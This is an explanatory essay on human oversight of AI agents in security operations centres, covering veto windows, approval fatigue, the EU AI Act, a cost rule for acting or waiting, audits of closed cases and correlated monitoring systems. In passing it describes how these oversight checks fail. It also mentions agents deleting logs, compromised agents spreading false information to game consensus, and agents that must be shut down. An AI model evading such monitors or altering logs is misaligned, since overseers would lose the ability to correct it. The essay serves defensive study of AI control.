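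A short veto window can still work if the decision depends on something the analyst already knows, for example, that tonight's payroll runs from the affected account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar arrangement in aviation, where pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency but may override it for reasons agreed in advance, such as the other pilot obviously ignoring their own system.

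An analyst who approves 300 actions in an eight-hour shift has more time, up to 96 seconds for each, and has complete causal power because nothing happens without their approval. Self-control is the weak point because few people can concentrate on hundreds of similar requests. If three of the 300 were mistakes and the analyst caught 5% of them, as Anthropic's tired testers did with dangerous commands, they would stop about one mistake every seven shifts. The analyst's intentions may suffer too. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. The log would then record human approval for every action, even though the analyst had made few real decisions.

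Sterz and colleagues do not count engineering decisions as oversight, though they do count adjusting a system's parameters to improve its results. By that standard, an engineer who set the agent's rules last month and never sees its actions is not an overseer, but would become one by studying the results each week and correcting the rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow that even the absent engineer could have meaningful control, if the rules keep responding to the right reasons after circumstances change.

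Rules set in advance may not be enough for meaningful oversight. Suppose one rule isolates any computer that contacts a listed malicious address, and the list's supplier adds a payroll service by mistake. The rule then cuts off 400 computers in an afternoon. It works as the engineer specified but defeats its purpose, which was to keep the company working. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of failure in general terms, noting that a system can respond perfectly to narrow, immediate reasons while failing to respond to more distant ones. An analyst watching the agent would probably have noticed after a few dozen computers. A limit on isolations per hour would also have helped, if the engineer had thought to set one.

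A reviewer who looks afterwards and can undo the agent's actions often has the best epistemic access of the four supervisors. The reviewer has time to investigate and can see the consequences, since an accountant who is wrongly locked out will complain. Sterz and colleagues count reversing faulty decisions as oversight. But the reviewer's causal power depends on what the agent did. The reviewer can re-enable an account in a minute, but cannot restore a payment deadline missed during the lockout or a log that the agent deleted. Reopening a wrongly closed alert does not bring back stolen files, and nobody complains about an alert that the agent should have left open. This reviewer is therefore much better able to correct unnecessary actions than missed attacks.

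### The dispute over approval

Some people hold that a person should approve every consequential action. In the weapons debate, scholars such as Peter Asaro insist that a person decide to start each individual attack, close to the time it happens. Mitchell and colleagues give perhaps the best reason for requiring approval of AI agents' actions. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list and test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, and somebody has to judge the actions as they happen.

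The usual reply is that approval takes too much time and catches too few mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 isolations, 95 of them correct, and an approver spends ten minutes on each and catches half the mistakes. Approval prevents two or three wrong isolations but gives the attacker ten more minutes in the 95 correct cases. That might be worth it on a hospital ward but probably not for office laptops. Supporters of approval can answer that only a handful of actions a day should count as "consequential", which would leave the approver rested. The dispute is then partly about which actions those are.

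At RSAC, a large security conference, several executives argued in March 2026 for looser human supervision of AI. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, calling a human in the loop "just too slow" against an attack by agents. Emma Smith, head of security at Vodafone, wanted people on the loop, getting insights from AI instead of reviewing everything. On this view, people set policies, watch the overall results and deal with exceptions.

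Smith's best argument, which does not depend on speed, is that human approval relies on people behaving correctly, and security teams already trust technical controls more than controls of that kind. DeSousa's argument is weaker because the 30-second attacks deSousa mentioned are close to the record, not the average, and because Google sells security products.

Supervision by policy also has a counterpart in the weapons debate. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch a weapon, even if nobody approves the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require being close to the action, but reply that a procedure works only if the people following it understand the weapon. A commander would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, its resistance to tampering, and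 whether staff could switch it off in time. Likewise, a SOC that supervises by policy needs a policy author who understands the agent well, and it has to find the errors that the agent does not report as exceptions.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in an international report on AI safety research that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

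For some defensive tasks, others would remove the person altogether. Shaun Khalfan, head of security at PayPal, told the conference that the company does this where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Gonen Fink of the security company Palo Alto Networks favours full automation for known threats and human review of new ones. The best reason for full automation is that when the organisation has already decided what to do, waiting for a person's approval only delays the response.

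It is hard to be certain about a pattern, however. Even if all 300 earlier matches were attacks, up to 1% of future matches could still be harmless, by the same calculation as for alerts that a team ignores. And knowing that a computer is infected is not enough to decide whether to disconnect it, since the same malware calls for different responses on a receptionist's laptop and on a machine that controls a ventilator. Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the security startup Permiso, told CRN that people who take down the chief executive's email worry about getting fired. Nguyen wants security teams to have more power to act despite such risks. But the worry also reflects the real harm a shutdown can do, which an autonomous system will take into account only if somebody designs it to.

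Dave Aitel of OpenAI predicted at RSAC that people would soon stop reviewing each change to software code, and said that nobody inspects a calculator's internal operations. People can leave a calculator alone because it gives the right answer whatever numbers they enter, which is the kind of reliability that tracking requires. Defenders of full autonomy would need to show that their systems are reliable in the same way. Some simple playbooks nearly are, but few SOCs could show this for an agent that investigates unfamiliar intrusions.

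### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Sterz and colleagues explain that, under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and intervene in, override or reverse what the system does. These requirements do not include approving every action in advance, so a person on the loop could meet them.

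Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard had just appeared and the rest were still in development.

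Even then, Article 14 will probably not apply to most SOC tools. It covers AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that systems used solely for cybersecurity fall outside that category. In an example from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, AI that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions is not high-risk because it serves only cybersecurity, alerts staff, and operates separately from the systems that control the physical grid.

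An agent that could disconnect the grid's control computers would fit that example less well. The amended Act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, and a wrong disconnection might do that. The Act's Annex III also covers some uses of AI in employment, so a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats would need a separate analysis.

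Whether security software inside products counts as high-risk is also unsettled. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier document on wireless devices in which the Commission interpreted the category more broadly. The July amendment probably narrows that interpretation, because it excludes products that need outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety.

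The AI Act's article on human oversight covers causal power and epistemic access better than attention. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn an analyst about the bias, but the analyst's employer decides whether they must approve 300 actions a shift.

### Green's objection and accountability

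Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and found that they relied on people to do things that, according to the evidence, people mostly cannot do. The policies then make a flawed system seem acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to correct it. When the system fails, the vendor and the organisation that bought it can blame the overseer.

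The 20-second veto shows how this could happen in a SOC. Suppose the agent wrongly disables the accounts of an entire finance department. The incident report could truthfully record that an analyst had a chance to object and did not. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

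The two accounts of oversight help to resist this. Under the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, the analyst was not responsible because the analyst lacked epistemic access. Tracing responsibility back leads to whoever chose the 20-second window. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job, and that designers must make such a check possible. An analyst who knew the window was too short and said nothing might therefore bear some of the blame, but one who complained and was ignored by managers would not.

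Organisations still have reason to keep human oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and a person with real authority to refuse offers some protection even if they rarely use it. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review its case.

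Green was writing about governments, whose algorithms can affect people's liberty or welfare payments. A company that buys a bad triage agent suffers from the resulting break-ins, so it has more reason to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. However, the customers whose data it holds also suffer, and they had no say in the purchase. The burden of proof could still apply in a SOC. Before counting an analyst's approval as a safeguard, the organisation would plant errors among the requests and report internally how many the analysts stopped. If they stopped only 5%, it could not reasonably use their approvals to justify giving the agent more power.

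## Dividing decisions between people and machines

Some attacks move too fast for careful human review, so an organisation has to choose which actions a machine may take before a person has looked at the case.

### A rule for acting at once

Suppose an agent can isolate a computer now, or wait for an analyst who will then make the right decision. Let

- p be the probability that the alert is real
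- D be the damage expected from waiting, if it is real
- H be the harm of isolating the computer, if it is not

Waiting does damage only if the attack is real, so its expected cost is p × D. Acting at once does needless harm only if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × H. If the attack is real, the analyst would isolate the computer anyway, so that disruption is about the same either way and drops out. The agent should therefore act at once when

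p × D > (1 − p) × H

Say that p is 0.3 and D is $200,000:

| Computer | H | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | $5,000 | $3,500 | $60,000 | Isolate now | 2.4% |
| Hospital medication server | $2,000,000 | $1,400,000 | $60,000 | Wait | 90.9% |

The last column is H / (H + D). It has the same form as the threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir propose for escalating alerts, but D covers only the damage done during the wait, not all the damage from a missed attack. The example also shows why a SOC cannot set one level of autonomy for "containment". Both rows have the same action and evidence, and only the computer differs.

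D, the damage done while waiting, depends on how long the wait is. If the $200,000 in damage builds up evenly over 25 minutes, waiting for an analyst is worthwhile for the laptop only if the analyst can look within about a minute and a half, and for the server if the analyst can look within almost ten hours. Real damage builds up less evenly, since an intruder may do little for an hour and then encrypt everything in ten minutes.

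The rule also assumes that the analyst is right. If analysts stop only a share c of mistaken isolations, waiting prevents less harm, and the right-hand side becomes c × (1 − p) × H. For the server, this falls to $70,000 if c is 5%, the rate Anthropic's tired testers managed, which is barely more than the $60,000 cost of waiting. This doesn't justify letting the agent act, because the hospital would probably lose its server to a false alarm under either policy. The hospital needs a better check, such as a phone call to whoever runs the server.

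### Making mistakes cheaper

With these values of p and D, acting at once is better when H is below about $86,000. A SOC can often bring H below that limit by changing the action. Instead of isolating the medication server, the agent could block its internet connections and keep its connections to the wards. If a wrong block costs $1,000 a minute and nobody notices for eight hours, H is $480,000, which is still too high. If the block expires after 20 minutes unless a person renews it, H is $20,000.

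A narrow action also usually prevents less damage. If this one prevents half the damage, its expected benefit is 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000, against an expected harm of 0.7 × $20,000 = $14,000. The agent should therefore block the internet connections immediately and ask a person about the rest. The expiry time is safe only if somebody will look within 20 minutes, because otherwise a real intruder can wait for the block to expire.

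Reversibility lowers H in the same way, as long as the team can still reverse the action. If isolating a laptop cuts the connection the SOC would use to release it, someone has to find the laptop and release it in person.

### Estimating p and D

An AI system's confidence score is often a poor estimate of the probability that an alert is real. Calibration means adjusting the scores so that about 30% of the alerts with a score of 30% turn out to be real. This requires many past alerts whose outcomes the team knows. Even if 30 out of 100 past alerts with that score were real, the true share could still be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, and that share can change whenever attackers change their methods.

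Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrate their scores and add a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, because the model is unsure about it. The rule never changes a decision, because they already escalate every alert above about 9%. Uncertainty matters to the decision when an alert's probability is near that 9% threshold.

D is harder to estimate. IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.88 million in 2024, so D would be $200,000 if the wait raised the chance of such a breach by about four percentage points. Hardly any organisation knows whether 25 minutes makes that much difference. A few very expensive breaches also pull the average up, so it may not reflect a typical case.

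Rough estimates are good enough for clear cases. Isolating the laptop would still be right even if p were only 3%, and waiting would still be right for the server unless D exceeded $4.7 million. Accuracy matters most for cases in between, such as a file server that would cost $85,000 to isolate, where a small error in p reverses the decision.

### Containment authorised in advance

A team can make this calculation before any attack and turn the result into a standing permission. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), the agency advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also wants human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the two recommendations conflict unless the earlier approval counts. A permission for laptops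 might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate a laptop but keep its connection to the SOC |
| Trigger | A known sign of ransomware, or a calibrated probability above 10% |
| Exceptions | Servers, medical equipment and the SOC's own computers |
| Limit | Ten laptops an hour, then ask a person |
| Expiry | 60 minutes, unless an analyst renews it |
| Owner | The head of IT operations, who reviews every use each week |

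The limit is there because a company can manage without ten laptops for an hour, but losing all of them stops its work. With this limit, the faulty list in the earlier example would have cut off ten computers instead of 400. However, a worm as fast as SQL Slammer would reach the limit within half a minute. The system should therefore call in a person as soon as it reaches the limit, and the team might also authorise a second step in advance, such as closing the link between two parts of the network.

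Attackers can exploit such permissions. If five wrong passwords disable an account, anybody who knows the staff's usernames can lock them all out. A milder response, such as slowing down further attempts, is safer for triggers that an outsider can easily produce.

In their joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that agents should be unable to change their own privileges. They add that a request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

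### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The most expensive recent mistake by a fast defensive system came from a faulty update, not a decision by AI. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small update meant to help its software spot new attack techniques. The update referred to 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

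CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes but did not repair most of the computers that had already crashed, because they could not run long enough to download a fix. Staff had to start many of them in a special mode and delete a file by hand, which took days. The update disabled the means of reversing it, even though it had looked easy to reverse.

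CrowdStrike had let customers delay new versions of its program, but it sent detection updates to all of them at once because a late update leaves customers exposed to new attack techniques. After the outage, it began releasing these updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

Had the first stage covered 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came almost immediately, so even a short first stage would have revealed the fault. But staging delays protection for the other 99%. If one update in 10,000 were this harmful, staging would save an average of

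$5.4 billion × 0.99 / 10,000 ≈ $535,000

per update, counting only the largest US companies' losses. CrowdStrike would therefore have had good reason to skip the stages only when the delay would cost its customers more than that in total.

A SOC can contain threats in stages. An agent that plans to isolate 200 computers could start with five, check that they are infected, and then continue. The team can also try a new version of the agent on a small share of alerts first. Staging does not reveal every fault, because the first five computers may all be office laptops while the sixth runs a laboratory instrument.

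### Sending the right cases to people

When the agent has to ask for a review, it should send people the cases where their judgement is worth most. Until a person reviews an alert, the agent can choose whichever has the lower expected cost, waiting (p × D) or acting ((1 − p) × H). An immediate review therefore saves at most the smaller of these two amounts, which is $3,500 for the laptop and $60,000 for the medication server. If both reviews take five minutes, the analyst should take the server first. Choosing alerts only by their probability of attack would miss this difference, because it is 30% for both.

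Reviewers also catch fewer errors as requests pile up, so the right number to send depends on how busy they are as well as on the cases. In their submarine proposal, Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the crew's workload. They rate it as high if, for example, the vessel is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts, or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. They also estimate exposure, the likelihood of a real attack arriving through outside connections, which rises when communications are active.

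They keep the two separate because each can be high while the other is low:

| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Low workload** | The operator reviews more cases directly, which maintains skill | A routine communications window: the system escalates more readily |
| **High workload** | Evading a torpedo without outside communications: the system holds back low-value alerts | The choice depends on how important the alert is and whether the crew can reach help |

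The system then chooses one of four levels of review for each case:

1. Handle the case automatically and log it.
2. Have the operator check the single riskiest step in the machine's reasoning.
3. Have the operator audit all of the reasoning.
4. Send the case to a cyber team on shore, if communications allow.

As the operator's capacity falls, fewer cases reach the operator, and those that do tend to arrive as single steps rather than complete chains of reasoning. Reviewing a single step saves time but depends on the machine to identify its own riskiest step. If the mistake is in a different step, the operator may approve a sound step and miss the mistake.

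Nobody has tested the proposal. Conklin and colleagues call their thresholds candidates that need calibration, and some of the thresholds overlap. For example, twenty contacts count as a high workload, but contacts that are all more than about three nautical miles away count as a low or normal one, so twenty distant contacts fit both categories. They also warn that an attacker might influence the volume of alerts, but still use that volume to estimate the operator's capacity. An attacker who floods the display could then make the system show the operator less.

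An ordinary SOC could try a simpler version. It might measure workload as the number of open incidents per analyst, and exposure as the number of unpatched flaws that attackers are known to be using. A senior colleague on call could replace the team on shore. If an analyst is working alone at night with two open incidents and several unpatched web servers, both measures are high, and the system should wake the colleague rather than hold back alerts.

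### Auditing the cases the machine closed

Escalation does not catch attacks that the machine closes as harmless with high confidence. A team can find some of these attacks by auditing closed cases, but it has to choose between finding as many as possible and measuring how many there are.

The filter in an earlier example closed 951 alerts a day, one of them a real attack, which comes to 30 missed attacks in 30 days. Say that the filter is less sure about 100 of each day's closed alerts, and that 20 of the 30 missed attacks are among them. Auditors have time to check 40 alerts a day and recognise every attack they see:

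| Daily audit | Missed attacks found in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 40 at random from all 951 | 1.3 |
| 20 from the 100 doubtful, 20 from the 851 confident | 4.2 |
| 40 from the 100 doubtful | 8.0 |

Auditing only the doubtful alerts finds the most attacks but misses the ten among the confident ones. The split audit finds fewer but covers both groups. Each attack found among the doubtful alerts represents about five, because auditors check one in five of those alerts, while each attack found among the confident alerts represents about 43. Auditors would find one of the latter only about every four months, and they should treat it as a sign of a much larger problem.

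The selection should be random within each group, and neither the agent nor an attacker should be able to predict it. Auditors also need records that the agent cannot change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents without write access to logs.

A next-day audit is too late to stop fast ransomware, but it can still help against the many intruders who stay for weeks.

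### A second system as a check

How much a second AI system helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses a share m of attacks and their errors have correlation r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The earlier example of two filters, with 20 real alerts a day and m = 5%, covered only independent and identical errors. The middle row adds a case in between:

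| Correlation of errors | Both miss | One missed attack every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 20 days |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 3 days |
| 1 | 5% | 1 day |

Even a modest correlation between the attacks each system misses removes much of the benefit of using both. A team can measure it by giving both systems the same test attacks and counting how many both miss.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring several agents to agree on actions of moderate risk, and adding a person for high-risk actions. They also warn that one compromised agent can spread false information and exploit the way agents reach agreement. Requiring agreement prevents some wrong actions but also blocks some right ones. If two agents would each independently contain 95% of real attacks, they would agree to contain only about 90%.

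The second check is more valuable if it uses different evidence, not just the first agent's summary. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate for industrial systems, suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against vibration or temperature sensors, or with their own senses. For the accountant's login, the phone call is the equivalent check.

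### Prevention that needs no fast decision

All these designs try to make fast decisions safer, but prevention can remove the need for some fast decisions. For example, dividing a network into segments lowers D. If D falls from $200,000 to $10,000, the expected cost of waiting falls to 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000. That is less than the $3,500 expected cost of acting, so even the decision about the laptop can wait for an analyst.

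Segmentation also causes errors, since a badly placed barrier can block legitimate work. But the team can test each barrier during working hours and remove it if something breaks, instead of finding out during an attack. This strongly supports Hutchins's case for prevention.

Attacks by AI agents do not seem to have weakened the case for prevention. In an alert of 30 November, CISA said that attackers with tools built on AI agents use the same techniques and target the same flaws as before, but can attack more organisations, faster and by more routes (Zurier, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expressed the same view in the title of its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026).

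Prevention has limits, though. The intruder at the law firm never left the first machine, so barriers elsewhere in the network would not have stopped the attack. Old hospital equipment may be impossible to update, and rebuilding a large network can take years. A SOC still needs fast containment for the attacks that get through, but with a lower D it can use fast containment in fewer cases.

### Current official guidance

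Governments now recommend both faster containment of intrusions and tighter control of AI agents. Eddy (2026) reported the first recommendation on 3 December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. The joint guidance of May 2026, which CISA and the NCSC helped to write, supports tighter control by limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of this limit would rule out most SOC agents, because security logs are sensitive. Having people authorise containment in advance is probably the best way to meet both aims, and a simple playbook can often carry it out without an agent.

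The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC advises organisations to first ask how much autonomy an agent needs, and then choose between a human in, on or out of the loop based on what could go wrong. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for the agent and to monitor it in real time.

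Organisations may want to run agents only in office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. Attacks also happen outside office hours, so the initial restriction reduces protection when the fewest staff are working. An agent can lose instructions from its memory during a long task, so operators may need to repeat the important ones, and should also enforce limits by technical means. Operators must always be able to shut an agent down. Stopping the program may not be enough, so they should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the AI model.

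The US agencies NIST, CISA and the NSA have listed ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent itself goes wrong. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarises them.

The guidance on industrial systems is stricter, because these systems control physical equipment such as dams, generators and water treatment plants, and a mistake can injure people. CISA and its partners write that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. They advise operators to

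- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop
- keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails
- send data out of the industrial network to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent access to it
- compare the expected number of false alarms with the base rate of real faults
- maintain the staff's manual skills

The agencies also caution that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person therefore has to be in the loop before the AI acts. Under the act-or-wait rule, H is so large here that waiting is nearly always better, unless the system can fall back to a state engineers already know is safe.

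Attackers face no such restrictions. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The rule suggests this is partly because an attacker whose agent crashes a hospital server does not bear the harm, while a defender has to weigh all of it. But Martin adds that, as of September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

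Britain nevertheless plans to give defensive agents more to do. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC wants pairs of agents, one probing for weaknesses and the other defending, to work across government networks and critical infrastructure under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Some form of automated scanning of British networks already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC has set no date for it. Like CrowdStrike's update, such repairs would automatically change working systems, so they would need the same staged release and a way to undo them that still works when a repair goes wrong.
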